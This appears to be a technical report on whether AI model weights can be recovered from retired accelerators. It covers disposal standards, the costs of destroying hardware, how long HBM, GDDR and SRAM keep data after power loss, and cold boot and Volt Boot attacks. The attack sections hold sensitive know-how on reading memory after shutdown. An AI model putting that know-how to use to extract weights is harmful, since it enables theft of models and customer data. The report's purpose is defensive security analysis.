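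The rule covers only top secret data. An agency can lower the classification of volatile memory that held secret data after sanitizing it, even if the data sat there for months. The directorate is stricter about non-volatile media. Hard disks, flash and EEPROM all keep their classification, whether they held secret or top secret data. For EEPROM, the directorate's reason is that researchers have done little work on recovering data from it. A cautious owner could reason the same way about any memory that researchers have barely studied, although the directorate has not done so for volatile memory in general.

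ISM-0835 doesn't require an agency to destroy the accelerator. The agency can keep using it in systems authorized for top secret data, or destroy it and then formally approve the release of the remains.

### What destruction involves

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that bending, cutting or shooting a hole through a device may only damage it, leaving parts that a laboratory can still read.

Under the Information security manual, Australian agencies must destroy semiconductor memory with a government-approved furnace or incinerator, hammer mill, or disintegrator. A mill or disintegrator must leave no piece larger than 9 millimeters. The NSA updates its list of approved disintegrators quarterly. Its manual sets a size of 2 millimeters for shredded magnetic tape but none for solid-state devices, presumably because the NSA checks the size when it evaluates the machines.

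Nine millimeters is a large fragment size for HBM, because each die is only about a centimeter across. An H100 has 40 working HBM dies, which hold 2 gigabytes each. If a die covers 110 square millimeters, it holds about 18 megabytes per square millimeter. The table uses that figure to estimate how much data a square fragment can hold, both for one die and for a stack of eight that stays bonded together. It also gives the level at which Australian agencies must handle waste of that size. "Official" is the level for routine government business, and "protected" lies between official and secret.

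| Fragment size | Capacity, one die | Capacity, eight bonded dies | Handling after secret data | Handling after top secret data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 1.5 GB | 12 GB | secret | secret |
| 6 mm | 650 MB | 5 GB | protected | secret |
| 3 mm | 160 MB | 1.3 GB | official | official |

These figures are capacities, and a laboratory would recover far less. The cells will normally have lost their charge before the board reaches the mill, and a fragment has no working circuits to read them with, so the laboratory would have to examine individual cells for lasting traces. Particle size matters more for the board's flash chips, because a flash cell can keep its charge in a fragment.

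NIST is more skeptical of mechanical destruction. It advises against shredding and pulverizing, which leaves owners of sensitive data with disintegration, incineration and melting. But the distinction between pulverizing and disintegrating is hard to apply. The July draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard defines pulverizing as crushing something to a fine powder and disintegrating as breaking it into parts or small particles, so a method that NIST accepts could leave larger pieces than one it advises against. A hammer mill, which Australia allows, could fall under either definition.

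An accelerator is also awkward to feed into this equipment because the processor and its HBM stacks share one large package, usually under a heavy metal heat sink that staff would have to remove first. The NSA requires a machine approved for the particular device and refers questions about devices its manual doesn't cover to its own research center.

Burning avoids the problem of particle size, but silicon doesn't melt until about 1,410°C. At the NSA's threshold of 500°C, the packaging would burn and the dies would probably be left as brittle solids, not the "ash" in NIST's definition of incineration. The NSA evidently considers that temperature sufficient.

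In Australia, at least one person with a security clearance must watch the media until its destruction is complete. For the most closely tracked material, two people must watch and sign a certificate, and agencies may not hire a contractor to destroy it. The NSA wants staff to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris, which makes it harder to reassemble any one device.

Someone could steal a board intact from a storeroom or truck before it is destroyed. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest that organizations erase a device's encryption key before sending the device to a sanitization facility. Overwriting an accelerator's memory and cutting its power before shipment would serve the same purpose, so there is still reason to wipe accelerators that will be destroyed.

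### Disposal in security standards for weights

RAND proposes five security levels for developers protecting their weights, from a system that can stop amateurs to one that might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It treats discarded hardware as a real risk and, in discussing less secure copies of sensitive data, notes that several companies failed to destroy data on hard drives before disposing of them. *Picking AI’s Brain*, a summary of the RAND work by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists electronic waste disposal among the points where an attacker could get physical access to systems that hold weights.

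RAND's second level includes careful disposal of printed materials. The third requires developers to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a standard for organizations that handle sensitive government information. Under that standard, they must sanitize media before disposing of it or reusing it, but they don't have to destroy it.

At its fifth and highest level, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that of top secret compartmented information. This doesn't settle whether an owner should destroy the board, because government rules differ. Under the NSA manual, which covers such information, cutting the power would be enough to sanitize the HBM. Under Australia's top secret rules, an accelerator that had served one model for months could not leave the classified environment intact.

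As of a 2024 RAND report, AI companies had not settled whether some accelerators should be destroyed or never released. RAND cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples of voluntary frameworks that matched safety requirements to a model's risks, but said they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, let alone rules for retired accelerators.

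### What destruction costs

An owner who destroys accelerators gives up their resale value. Destruction pays for itself if

q × L > N × V

where q is the probability that selling the accelerators leads to a leak, L is the loss from that leak, N is the number of accelerators and V is the resale price of each. Suppose that a leak costs $200 million, roughly the training cost of Gemini Ultra, and that a used accelerator sells for $10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration.

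A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s, which means four servers with 32 accelerators in total. Destroying those 32 costs $320,000 in lost sales, which is worthwhile if selling them would create more than a 0.16% chance of a leak. Destroying 10,000 accelerators costs $100 million, so the chance would have to exceed 50%. Above 20,000, even a certain leak wouldn't justify destroying them, because a second leak of the same model adds little to the loss. On these numbers, the strict view makes sense for a few servers but not for a large fleet.

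The result depends heavily on L. Training cost may overstate the owner's loss, because the owner still has the model after a leak. It may understate the total harm if the model could help someone attack the public. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners to consider how long their data will remain sensitive. By the time an accelerator retires, competitors may have overtaken the models it ran, although an outdated model can still be dangerous. If the developer has published a model's weights, only the customers' data still needs protection.

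Owners who never release a failed accelerator also give up its warranty replacement and have to pay for a new one. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat hardware exchanged under warranty as outside the organization's control, whereas hardware sent for repair can stay within it if the work is done on site under supervision or the contract guarantees confidentiality. But a dead board is the easiest to justify destroying, since the owner can't overwrite it and it has little resale value.

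Destroying hardware also creates waste. SNIA (2022), a storage industry association, estimated that tens of millions of drives are destroyed every year, and complained that users demand this even when the drives can be completely and verifiably wiped. Destruction prevents reuse and makes valuable materials harder to recover. The same would apply to accelerators, which still work after a wipe.

Destroying accelerators can divert money and attention from greater risks. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for weak defenses against another. The two leaks it cites did not come from discarded hardware. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. In a retired server, the drives that held the weights file are a more obvious danger than HBM, because the drives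 keep a complete copy without power.

An owner can reduce these costs by recording which accelerators served which models. The owner could then destroy or keep only those that held its most valuable weights for months, and wipe and sell the rest.

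## How long GDDR, HBM and on-chip memory keep data without power

The official waits of five minutes, 10 minutes and an hour are long enough only if DRAM loses its data quickly once the power is off. Researchers have tested this on ordinary main memory by cutting the power and reading back what survived. The evidence on accelerators is less direct. Two groups have measured how long HBM2, an older generation of HBM, holds data without normal refresh, but they left the power on. There appear to be no published retention measurements for GDDR6.

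### Power-off tests on ordinary memory

*Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known measurements. The researchers filled parts of the memory in several computers with a pseudorandom pattern, cut the power for varying times, and counted the bits that had changed. The memory was at normal operating temperatures, between 25.5°C and 44.1°C. The computer that lost its data fastest reached an error rate of about 50%, which means complete loss, in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took over a minute.

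Every machine lost data slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, as expected if retention times vary widely from cell to cell. Newer machines tended to lose data faster, possibly because their smaller cells held less charge.

Nearly all the errors came from cells decaying to their empty, or ground, state. Fewer than 0.1% of bits flipped the other way, and the pattern of decay barely changed from one trial to the next. So a bit that still reads as the opposite of its ground state has almost certainly kept its original value, but a bit that matches its ground state may have decayed.

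Cooling made memory keep its data much longer. Halderman and colleagues chilled the memory of four running machines to about −50°C, then cut the power. After a minute, at least 99.9% of the bits were still correct on all four. They also left one machine's modules in liquid nitrogen for an hour and found 14,000 bit errors in a one-megabyte region. That is 0.17% of the bits, although the article gives 0.13%. They concluded that data might survive for hours or days with enough cooling.

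Main memory has changed a great deal since 2008, but newer tests give similar results. The firmware company 3mdeb wrote a program that fills a computer's memory with a pattern and checks it after a power cut. *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) describes the program, which records the machine, the temperature and the time without power for each run. According to 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests*, most DDR4 and DDR5 modules probably lose any useful data in less than 10 seconds at room temperature. One module took about two minutes, so the company advises anyone who hasn't tested their own hardware to wait that long. It found no practical difference between DDR4 and DDR5, or between a normal shutdown and a sudden power cut.

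3mdeb's results apply only to memory without ECC. On a Supermicro server board with ECC memory, 3mdeb saw only a fixed pattern, usually zeros, that the firmware wrote over the whole memory at startup. The firmware does this because reading uninitialized ECC memory would trigger errors and halt the machine. Data center accelerators normally use ECC too, so the tests produced no retention results for the kind of memory most like theirs.

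For most of the modules 3mdeb tested, the official waits leave plenty of margin. Suppose, pessimistically, that a typical cell has a retention time of 10 seconds. Its charge halves 30 times during NIST's old five-minute wait, and it's unlikely that even one of its 40,000 electrons remains. But if the slow module's typical cell has a retention time of two minutes, it keeps about 18% of its charge after five minutes and 3% after ten, and only the NSA's one-hour wait would empty it. The chip would misread such a cell after either of the two shorter official waits, but a laboratory that could measure charge directly might still read it correctly.

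### The weakest cell and the typical cell

Memory standards specify how often a controller must refresh each row. A GDDR6 controller sends a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds on average and refreshes every row once in 16 or 32 milliseconds, according to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). Lin and colleagues measured an interval of 22 milliseconds on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. They needed the figure for a Rowhammer attack, which flips bits by opening neighboring rows so often that a cell loses its charge before the next refresh. The HBM2 standard sets a minimum retention time of 32 milliseconds, according to *Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors* (Kwon, Wen and colleagues, 2022).

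Graphics memory can still hold data a thirtieth of a second after a power cut, because manufacturers set the refresh interval for the leakiest cells. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) describes an experiment on 24 ordinary DRAM chips from three manufacturers at room temperature. Researchers lengthened the refresh interval in steps from the standard 64 milliseconds to about eight seconds. No chip showed an error until the interval reached one second, about 16 times the standard, and errors rose steeply beyond that.

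Even a retention time of one second describes only the weakest cell. *ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun et al., 2025) reports that individual DRAM cells retain data for anywhere from milliseconds to many hours. In its DDR4 tests, which covered intervals of up to about a second, nearly every row had at least one failed cell at 95°C, but no row in the Samsung modules did at 45°C. A row of a DDR4 module has 65,536 bits, so counting rows with errors can suggest almost total failure when nearly all the data is intact.

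An attacker trying to copy a model's weights needs typical memory cells to keep their data, because the weights are spread across billions of cells. The refresh interval is a poor guide to how long typical cells do this. GDDR6's refresh interval is 22 milliseconds, about a third of DDR4's 64. All of GDDR6's cells might leak three times faster, or only its weakest cells might, or manufacturers might expect graphics cards to run hotter.

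### Retention tests on HBM2

Kwon and colleagues measured how soon the weakest cells in HBM2 lose data, using an Intel development board on which an FPGA shares its package with two HBM2 stacks. They wrote known values to one-sixteenth of a stack, stretched the refresh cycle from 64 milliseconds to as much as two seconds, waited four seconds and read the values back. At 70°C, a plausible temperature for a working accelerator, the first four errors appeared at a cycle of half a second. At two seconds there were 37,837 errors, still less than 0.003% of the cells.

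Kwon and colleagues wanted to use the errors as a thermometer for the inside of the stack, so they had no reason to measure the typical cell. Their data does allow a rough estimate. They assumed that the logarithms of the retention times follow a bell curve, and for intervals above about three-quarters of a second at 70°C they fitted the line

Z = 0.85 × ln t − 16.82

where t is the time between refreshes in microseconds and Z is the distance from the middle of the curve in standard deviations. The measured errors all lie below Z = −4.4. The typical cell is at Z = 0, and solving for t gives about 390 seconds, or six and a half minutes. Another of their lines, fitted to all the intervals, gives about two minutes.

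Estimating the median from the leakiest 0.003% of cells is a long extrapolation, and the true figure could easily fall outside this range. But a DDR4 result suggests that the median is on the order of minutes. Yüksel and colleagues left part of a Samsung DDR4 module idle and unrefreshed for 16 seconds, at 85°C according to their standard settings. About 416 of the 65,536 bits in each row flipped, or 0.6%. The HBM2 line gives 1.7% for the same temperature and interval.

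Yüksel and colleagues also left four Samsung HBM2 chips idle for one, two and four seconds, as part of a study of how activity in one row drains cells in distant rows that share its bit lines. For HBM2, they compared the number of these disturbance errors with the number of retention errors but did not state how many cells failed. They expect HBM2 to otherwise behave like DDR4 because both use the same kind of cell array. Lin and colleagues likewise describe the inside of a DRAM chip as similar in GDDR and HBM.

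### Why power-off tests give shorter times

If HBM2 behaved the same way after a power cut, the official waits would be too short. Charge leaks more slowly at room temperature than at 70°C, and the two HBM2 lines would give typical retention times of roughly 20 minutes and just over an hour. After the NSA's one-hour wait, between 14% and 54% of the charged cells would still hold a readable bit. Three days without power would reduce the higher figure to about 0.02%, so on this assumption an ordinary sale would be safe, but a quick swap between servers would not.

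The power-off tests on DDR4 suggest that this assumption is wrong. 3mdeb found that most DDR4 modules lost their useful data within 10 seconds at room temperature. The Samsung module that Yüksel and colleagues tested was about 60 degrees hotter, which should have made it leak charge much faster, yet it lost under 1% of its bits in 16 seconds. The two tests used different modules, and restarting the computer may have damaged some of 3mdeb's data, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

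The more likely explanation is that DRAM leaks less while the chip has power, even without refresh. Yüksel and colleagues explain that manufacturers keep the silicon under each cell's transistor at a negative voltage, which reduces leakage when the transistor is off. An idle chip also holds its bit lines at half the supply voltage. When the power fails, the negative voltage disappears and the bit lines drift toward zero, so a full cell loses charge faster because its transistor leaks more and the voltage difference between the cell and its bit line is larger.

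Yüksel and colleagues measured part of this effect with the power on. When they lowered the average bit-line voltage from the full supply voltage to zero, the number of cells that failed over 16 seconds rose by a factor of 1.65 in the SK Hynix chips, 7.5 in Samsung's and 26 in Micron's. They didn't test the loss of the negative voltage.

GDDR and HBM cells have the same basic structure as DDR4 cells, so they probably also lose data much faster without power than in refresh tests. Most of an accelerator's memory should be unreadable within seconds or a few minutes at room temperature. An hour without power therefore seems ample and five minutes seems adequate, but these estimates are inferred from DDR4, a different kind of memory.

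### How temperature changes retention

A DRAM cell's retention time falls exponentially as temperature rises. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), a survey that also covers DRAM, shows this with measurements from real chips, normalized to each cell's retention time at 50°C. The effect varies widely between cells, so any single rule describes an average.

Kwon and colleagues provide a figure for HBM2. They reached the same error rate with a refresh cycle of 1.022 seconds at 70°C and 0.64 seconds at 80°C. Retention was therefore about 1.6 times longer at the lower temperature, which gives the rule

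R(T₂) = R(T₁) × 1.6^((T₁ − T₂)/10)

where R is the retention time and T₁ and T₂ are temperatures in degrees Celsius. Retention roughly doubles with every 15 degrees of cooling.

Two measurements taken 10 degrees apart cannot establish the retention time at −50°C. Physicists often describe heat-driven leakage with a different formula, in which the logarithm of the retention time rises linearly with one over the absolute temperature. Fitted to the same two measurements, it gives similar retention times near 70°C but much longer ones in the cold. The table applies both formulas to a cell that holds its bit for one second in a working accelerator.

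| Temperature | Situation | Exponential rule | Steeper formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°C | accelerator at work | 1 second | 1 second |
| 20°C | storeroom | 10 seconds | 17 seconds |
| −50°C | memory chilled with spray | about 5 minutes | about 2 hours |

The steeper formula predicts that the cell would effectively never lose its charge in liquid nitrogen, at −196°C. Halderman and colleagues counted 14,000 errors after an hour in liquid nitrogen, so some cells must leak in ways that depend less on temperature.

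A real accelerator cools gradually after a power cut. The heavy heat sink on top of the HBM stays warm for a while, so in the first seconds the cells leak charge almost as fast as they do in operation. The dies in a stack also differ slightly in temperature. Kwon and colleagues found more errors in two channels, which they took to be closer to the hot logic die at the bottom. But the spread in errors across all eight channels matched a temperature difference of only about two degrees. At that difference, the coolest cells hold their data about 10% longer than the warmest, so an attacker would gain little by choosing a particular die.

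Temperature also affects the refresh rate while the memory is running. Intel's guide to its HBM2E interface describes a register that holds the memory's temperature and the corresponding refresh band. The refresh interval measured on a hot card may therefore be shorter than on the same card when cool.

### On-chip SRAM

On a GPU, SRAM holds only small blocks of weights at a time, but some other accelerators can keep weights in SRAM for as long as the model is in use. Groq's first inference chip has 230 megabytes of on-chip SRAM and no external DRAM for weights, so operators spread a model across hundreds of chips. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM.

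SRAM loses its data much faster than DRAM. In *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues wrote a black-and-white picture of Einstein into two kilobytes of a microcontroller's SRAM, cut its power for a set time and read the picture back. At room temperature, damage became visible after about 14 milliseconds, and the picture was gone after 45. The average cell lasted about 24 milliseconds. At −25°C, the picture was almost perfect after 600 milliseconds.

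Hoque and colleagues explain these times with a simple model. When the supply fails, charge on the cell's high side leaks away through transistors that are nominally off. The retention time is roughly

t ≈ C × ΔV / I

where C is the capacitance of the cell's internal wiring, ΔV is the voltage it can lose before the bit becomes unreadable, and I is the leakage current. The current falls exponentially as the transistors' threshold voltage rises relative to the temperature, so cooling the chip makes the data last longer.

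The measurements suggest that SRAM is more sensitive to temperature than the HBM2 rule predicts. Cooling the microcontroller from room temperature to −25°C made the period of little or no damage more than forty times longer, so it at least doubled, on average, with every 10 degrees of cooling. If that trend continued, the microcontroller would keep its data for several seconds at −50°C. That is long enough for someone to restart a chilled machine, but it makes no difference for a board that spends even a minute unplugged at room temperature.

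The SRAM in modern accelerators may lose data even sooner. Hoque and colleagues also compared three SRAM chips with features of 250, 150 and 90 nanometers, and found that data disappeared sooner from chips with smaller features because smaller transistors leaked more. Current accelerators use far smaller transistors, but the trend may not continue steadily, since chipmakers have changed the shape of their transistors partly to reduce leakage. No such measurements of a Groq or Cerebras chip appear to be public. Even if their SRAM held data a hundred times longer than the microcontroller's, it would lose everything within about five seconds at room temperature.

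All of these times assume that the SRAM loses power. *SRAM Has No Chill* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2022) describes an attack called Volt Boot, which uses the separate power supplies inside a chip to keep the SRAM powered while the rest of the chip restarts. The attacker doesn't need to cool the chip or work quickly, because the data never starts to decay. However, the attacker must attach a supply before the power goes off, so the risk is to machines an attacker can reach while they are running, not to boards that have been in storage.

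### The missing measurements

The main missing evidence is a power-off decay curve for the memory in current accelerators, which is mostly GDDR6, HBM2e and HBM3 or newer. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied Rowhammer on GPU memories such as GDDR6, HBM2e and HBM3 because there was no open-source platform for testing them. The lack of a platform also makes retention tests difficult.

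HBM2 is easier to test, because FPGA boards let researchers control it directly. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023) describes a suitable rig, in which a controller adjusts a heating pad and a fan to hold the memory at a chosen temperature. To measure how long data lasts without power, researchers would write a random pattern with ECC off, cut the board's power, restore it, and compare what they read with what they wrote. They would repeat this with power cuts from one second to an hour, at both working and room temperature. They would also need a control run with the shortest possible power cut, to measure how much data the restart itself destroys.

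HBM2 would be harder to test in extreme cold. According to an Altera support page on Stratix 10 FPGAs, HBM2 has a minimum operating temperature of 0°C, and the controller on Intel's boards stays in reset until the chip is at least that warm. Researchers could chill the memory while the power was off, but they would have to warm it before reading it, and the cells would leak faster as it warmed.

The obvious starting point for testing how long GDDR6 keeps data is a graphics card that lets the user turn off ECC, like the one Lin and colleagues attacked. The test would work only if the card's firmware and driver don't clear the memory at startup. If they do, someone would have to unsolder the chips and build a tester for them.

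The most useful result would be the share of cells, in each type of memory, that hold their charge too long for the official waits to drain them. These are cells with a retention time above about 19 seconds for NIST's old five-minute wait, and above about four minutes for the NSA's one-hour wait. Their share would show how much margin the waits have, and how soon after shutdown a technician could safely move an accelerator to another server without wiping it first.

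## Whether the memory of an accelerator could be read after a power cut

An attacker can recover data from the charge left in a memory cell only if a working memory controller can read it before it drains away. Researchers have recovered data from ordinary computers by restarting the machine with their own software or by moving its memory modules to another machine. Both methods are harder on an accelerator, because its memory and controller stay together on one board and the manufacturer decides what software may start that board.

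### How cold boot attacks read memory

*Lest We Remember*, by Halderman and colleagues, describes versions of the attack that get around progressively stronger defenses. The simplest is an ordinary restart. The memory stays powered, so nothing decays, but the operating system can wipe secrets before it shuts down. Briefly cutting the power instead prevents that wipe, though a few bits decay. If the machine clears its memory at startup, the attacker can chill the modules, cut the power and move them to a computer that does not.

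In every version of the attack, the data stops decaying once a controller starts refreshing the memory again, so the copying can be slow. Halderman and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to copy a gigabyte, and at that rate an H100's 80 gigabytes would take 40 minutes. Starting a full operating system would overwrite much of the memory, so they wrote copying programs of about 10 kilobytes.

### Moving the memory to another machine

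Anyone who can open a server can pull out a main memory module in seconds, but GDDR chips are soldered to the board. The usual way to remove one is to heat it until the solder melts, at about 217°C for common lead-free solder. By the exponential rule fitted to HBM2, a cell that holds its bit for 10 seconds at room temperature would hold it for about a millisecond at that temperature. This extrapolates far beyond the temperatures anyone measured, but the heat would almost certainly destroy the data.

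A laboratory could instead cut the chip out of the board without heating it. It would have to keep the chip frozen throughout and connect it to a tester built for that type of memory. It would also have to work out where each piece of data belonged, since a GPU spreads consecutive addresses over many banks and rows. Nvidia keeps that mapping secret, but Lin and colleagues worked out the row mapping of an RTX A6000 by experiment, so the secrecy would slow a laboratory down without stopping it.

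HBM is even harder to remove, because it shares a package with the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, examines the security of the H100's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data even from the people who run the server. The paper excludes attacks that open the package to probe the HBM, on the grounds that the memory's dense layers make such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. This is an expert judgment that the researchers did not test.

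An attacker could also move the whole accelerator to another server, since data center cards and modules are removable. This helps the attacker less than moving main memory would. According to 3mdeb, clearing memory at startup protects only modules that stay in the computer, because an attacker who moves them chooses the next machine and its firmware. An accelerator's memory controller and firmware move with its memory, so moving the board avoids any clearing by the old server but not by the accelerator itself. The board also spends minutes without power during the move.

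The server's main memory, which may still hold a copy of the weights file, has none of this protection.

### Restarting the accelerator under other software

*DeepFreeze* (2021) points out that an attacker who cannot remove stacked memory may still be able to exploit a weak startup sequence. On a GPU, the attack's success depends on whether anything clears the memory between the restart and the attacker's first read.

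The closest published test is more than a decade old. In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues wrote recognizable strings into the memory of two Nvidia GPUs, restarted the machine or the GPU in various ways, and searched for the strings. One GPU was a workstation card without ECC, and the other was a data center card whose ECC could be turned on or off.

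| Event between writing and searching | No ECC, or ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Software restart of the computer | strings found | nothing found |
| Reset of the GPU alone | strings found | nothing found |
| Hard reboot | nothing found | nothing found |

These tests were repeated with a method that steps through the GPU's physical memory one megabyte at a time, without using Nvidia's programming interface. The results were the same, so the strings were not hidden in a part of memory that ordinary programs could not reach.

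Laptops behaved similarly. hsmr.cc's *The Palinopsia Bug*, which Bastian (2015) announced on a security mailing list, describes tests on laptops with AMD and Nvidia graphics. The testers opened a document in Windows on a Lenovo ThinkPad, restarted the laptop from the lock screen into a Linux system, and displayed the contents of the graphics memory. Fragments of the old screen appeared, some of them readable. They did the same with a private encryption key opened in a text editor under Tails, an operating system designed to leave no traces. The testers report in one place that all four laptops kept their graphics memory through a restart, and in another that three did. They advised users to turn the computer off.

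Neither test shows how long the power has to be off. Maurice and colleagues give no duration for the hard reboot and did not cool the cards. Their negative result has at least two possible explanations: the cells may have drained in the seconds before the power returned, or the GPU may have overwritten them at startup. A memory controller has to calibrate its connection to the memory after a power loss and may write test patterns as it does so. Restoring power faster or cooling the cards might help an attacker if the cells drained, but not if the GPU overwrote them.

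### What ECC and signed firmware do at startup

ECC explains why the strings disappeared from the data center card after a software restart. Something must write the whole memory once before the controller can safely read it, as on the Supermicro server board that 3mdeb tested.

Maurice and colleagues found that Nvidia's card cleared its memory only when the driver loaded with ECC on. Old data survived if they configured the driver to stay loaded between programs or turned ECC off. They concluded that Nvidia cleared the memory to make ECC work, not for security.

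Maurice and colleagues recommend that owners turn ECC on and then reload the driver or reset the GPU, which cleared the memory of their card. This was more thorough than a wiping program that requests all available memory. After running such a program, they still recovered some old data, probably because the remaining space was too fragmented for the program to claim. But the clearing is a side effect, so it is a weak basis for a guarantee. Nvidia could change when it happens without regarding that as a security change, and the result comes from a GPU generation launched in 2012.

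If the card's driver does the clearing, the old data stays in memory after a restart until the driver loads, and someone using different software might read it before then. A thief who can restart a machine can also change its settings, and on that card a change to the ECC setting took effect at the next reset. Maurice and colleagues did not report trying to turn ECC off between writing the data and searching for it.

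Newer GPUs reduce this risk by restricting what code can run on them. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, traces these restrictions over four generations. The V100 checked its firmware for tampering, and the T4 also encrypted it so that attackers could not study it. The A100 generation added a separate chip that also rejects firmware Nvidia has withdrawn. The H100 runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and its hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. An attacker therefore can't install firmware that skips a clearing step.

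However, signatures control only whose code runs, not what it does. If Nvidia's own firmware leaves old data in place, an attacker can start the server under another operating system, load Nvidia's genuine driver and read the memory. Gu and colleagues note that when the H100 is not in confidential mode, the server's administrator can read the GPU's memory directly over the link to the main processor.

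The answer is much clearer for a GPU in confidential mode. According to Gu and colleagues, who worked partly from Nvidia's patents, a security processor on the GPU can trigger a reset that deletes the encryption keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the server can see it. The setting that turns the mode on is stored in a small non-volatile chip on the board, and changing it takes effect only after a reset, so someone who turned the mode off to read the memory would trigger the wipe first.

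The evidence that an H100 clears its memory in its ordinary mode is indirect. Data center GPUs normally run with ECC on, so a modern accelerator probably overwrites its memory at some point during startup. An owner who depends on this should ask the manufacturer when the overwrite happens and whether it covers all of the memory.

### What memory encryption covers

Encryption would make leftover data unreadable even if the accelerator never cleared its memory. If the processor encrypted everything it sent to DRAM and held the key only in its own SRAM, a power cut would erase the key within a fraction of a second, long before the DRAM cells drained. The power cut would then be what NIST calls a cryptographic erase.

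The H100's confidential mode encrypts data travelling between the server's processor and the GPU, because an attacker might tap that connection. The GPU then decrypts the data and stores it in HBM as plaintext, as Gu and colleagues explain. Nvidia left the HBM unencrypted because it considered memory inside the package safe from common physical attack tools, and this also lets the GPU use its memory at full speed. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists memory encryption among the features of the H100's generation, which an owner could wrongly take to mean that the contents of the HBM are encrypted.

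Nvidia treats memory outside the GPU package differently from memory inside it. According to release notes from August (NVIDIA, 2025), the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a data center card with GDDR, encrypts traffic to and from its own memory in confidential mode. For the H100 and the newer B200, the notes describe encrypted transfers to and from the server, but no encryption of their HBM. Ordinary GDDR chips cannot decrypt anything, so the RTX card's memory presumably holds the data encrypted. A power cut then counts as a cryptographic erase only if the key disappears, and Nvidia does not say in the notes where the card keeps the key or whether it generates a new one at each start.

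Few owners of large models could have relied on these modes in 2025. In that release, the standard confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, so it did not support a 140-gigabyte model split over two H100s. A separate mode for the H100 generation let eight GPUs work together but left the traffic between them unencrypted.

Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes every bus as "encrypted in transit", which covers data moving between chips. An owner would still need to ask Nvidia whether data stored in the HBM is also encrypted.

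Confidential computing protects the copy of the weights in main memory, but only on servers that run in this mode. Gu and colleagues explain that the server's processor encrypts the memory of each protected virtual machine with its own temporary key, so an attacker who pulled out a module would get only encrypted data.

Some ordinary processors also scramble what they write to main memory. Scrambling is weaker than encryption, and *DeepFreeze* lists scrambled memory among the targets of earlier cold boot attacks. The secret address mapping on GPUs is weaker still, because it changes where the data is stored but not the values. Neither would hinder someone who restarts the same accelerator, because its own controller would undo both.

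### Keeping on-chip memory powered

An attacker has almost no time to read data from SRAM once the power is off. In *SRAM Has No Chill*, Mahmod and Hicks first tried the traditional approach of cooling the chip, using a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer. They kept it in a cold chamber for an hour, cut its power for a few milliseconds and read its caches. At 0°C, −5°C and −40°C, about half the bits were wrong, no better than chance, so no data had survived. The microcontroller that Hoque and colleagues tested kept its data far longer in the cold, so one chip's result may not hold for another.

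The Volt Boot attack works because large chips divide their circuits into power domains, each with its own supply, so that they can adjust the voltage of each or turn it off. The supply pins connect to components on the circuit board, where an attacker can attach an outside source at the same voltage. The attacker then cuts the main power, restarts the chip under other software, and reads the SRAM, which the outside source has kept powered.

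Mahmod and Hicks tried this on three ARM processors from two manufacturers. On both Raspberry Pi models, the first-level caches and the vector registers kept their contents without error. But during startup, the Raspberry Pis' graphics processor overwrote the whole second-level cache, and the third chip's startup code overwrote about 5% of its on-chip memory. When the computer was running an ordinary operating system, background programs also pushed some data out of the cache. In those tests they recovered all of a 4-kilobyte array but only about 90% of one as large as the cache.

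An accelerator would share the weakness if its SRAM had a separate power supply that an attacker could reach on the board, nothing cleared the SRAM at startup, and the attacker could run software that reads it. Mahmod and Hicks suggest clearing SRAM in hardware at startup and refusing to start unsigned software. The H100 already runs only signed firmware, and in confidential mode a reset clears its registers, SRAM and main memory. An attacker would also gain little, because an H100's largest cache holds a tiny part of a big model.

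Groq's and Cerebras's accelerators are more attractive targets because they can keep the weights themselves in SRAM. Nobody appears to have published a Volt Boot test of either, or of any other AI accelerator. Supplying enough current would be one obstacle. The Raspberry Pi 4 drew 0.4 to 0.6 amps through the probe while running, but only 8 milliamps once the rest of the chip was off, which was enough to preserve about 320 kilobytes of first-level cache. If the current rose in proportion to the amount of memory, Groq's 230 megabytes would need about 6 amps and Cerebras's 44 gigabytes more than 1,000. These are only rough estimates because leakage varies with the manufacturing process, but a laboratory power supply can easily provide a few amps.

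The moment of the power cut is more demanding because the processor's cores briefly pull current from the outside source when their own supply disappears. If the voltage drops too far, the SRAM loses data. Mahmod and Hicks used a source that could deliver more than 3 amps for a chip that drew less than one. An accelerator that uses hundreds of watts at around one volt draws hundreds of amps. Unless its SRAM has a supply separate from the computing circuits, the attacker would need a much larger source and would have to attach it while the machine is still running.

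### What nobody has demonstrated

There appears to be no published cold boot attack on the memory of a discrete GPU (one with its own board and memory). The tests on older GPUs recovered data only while the memory still had power. Wang and Oswald's classification of known GPU attacks includes attacks on hardware design, on side channels such as timing and power use, and on reliability through deliberately induced faults. It has no category for reading memory after a power cut.

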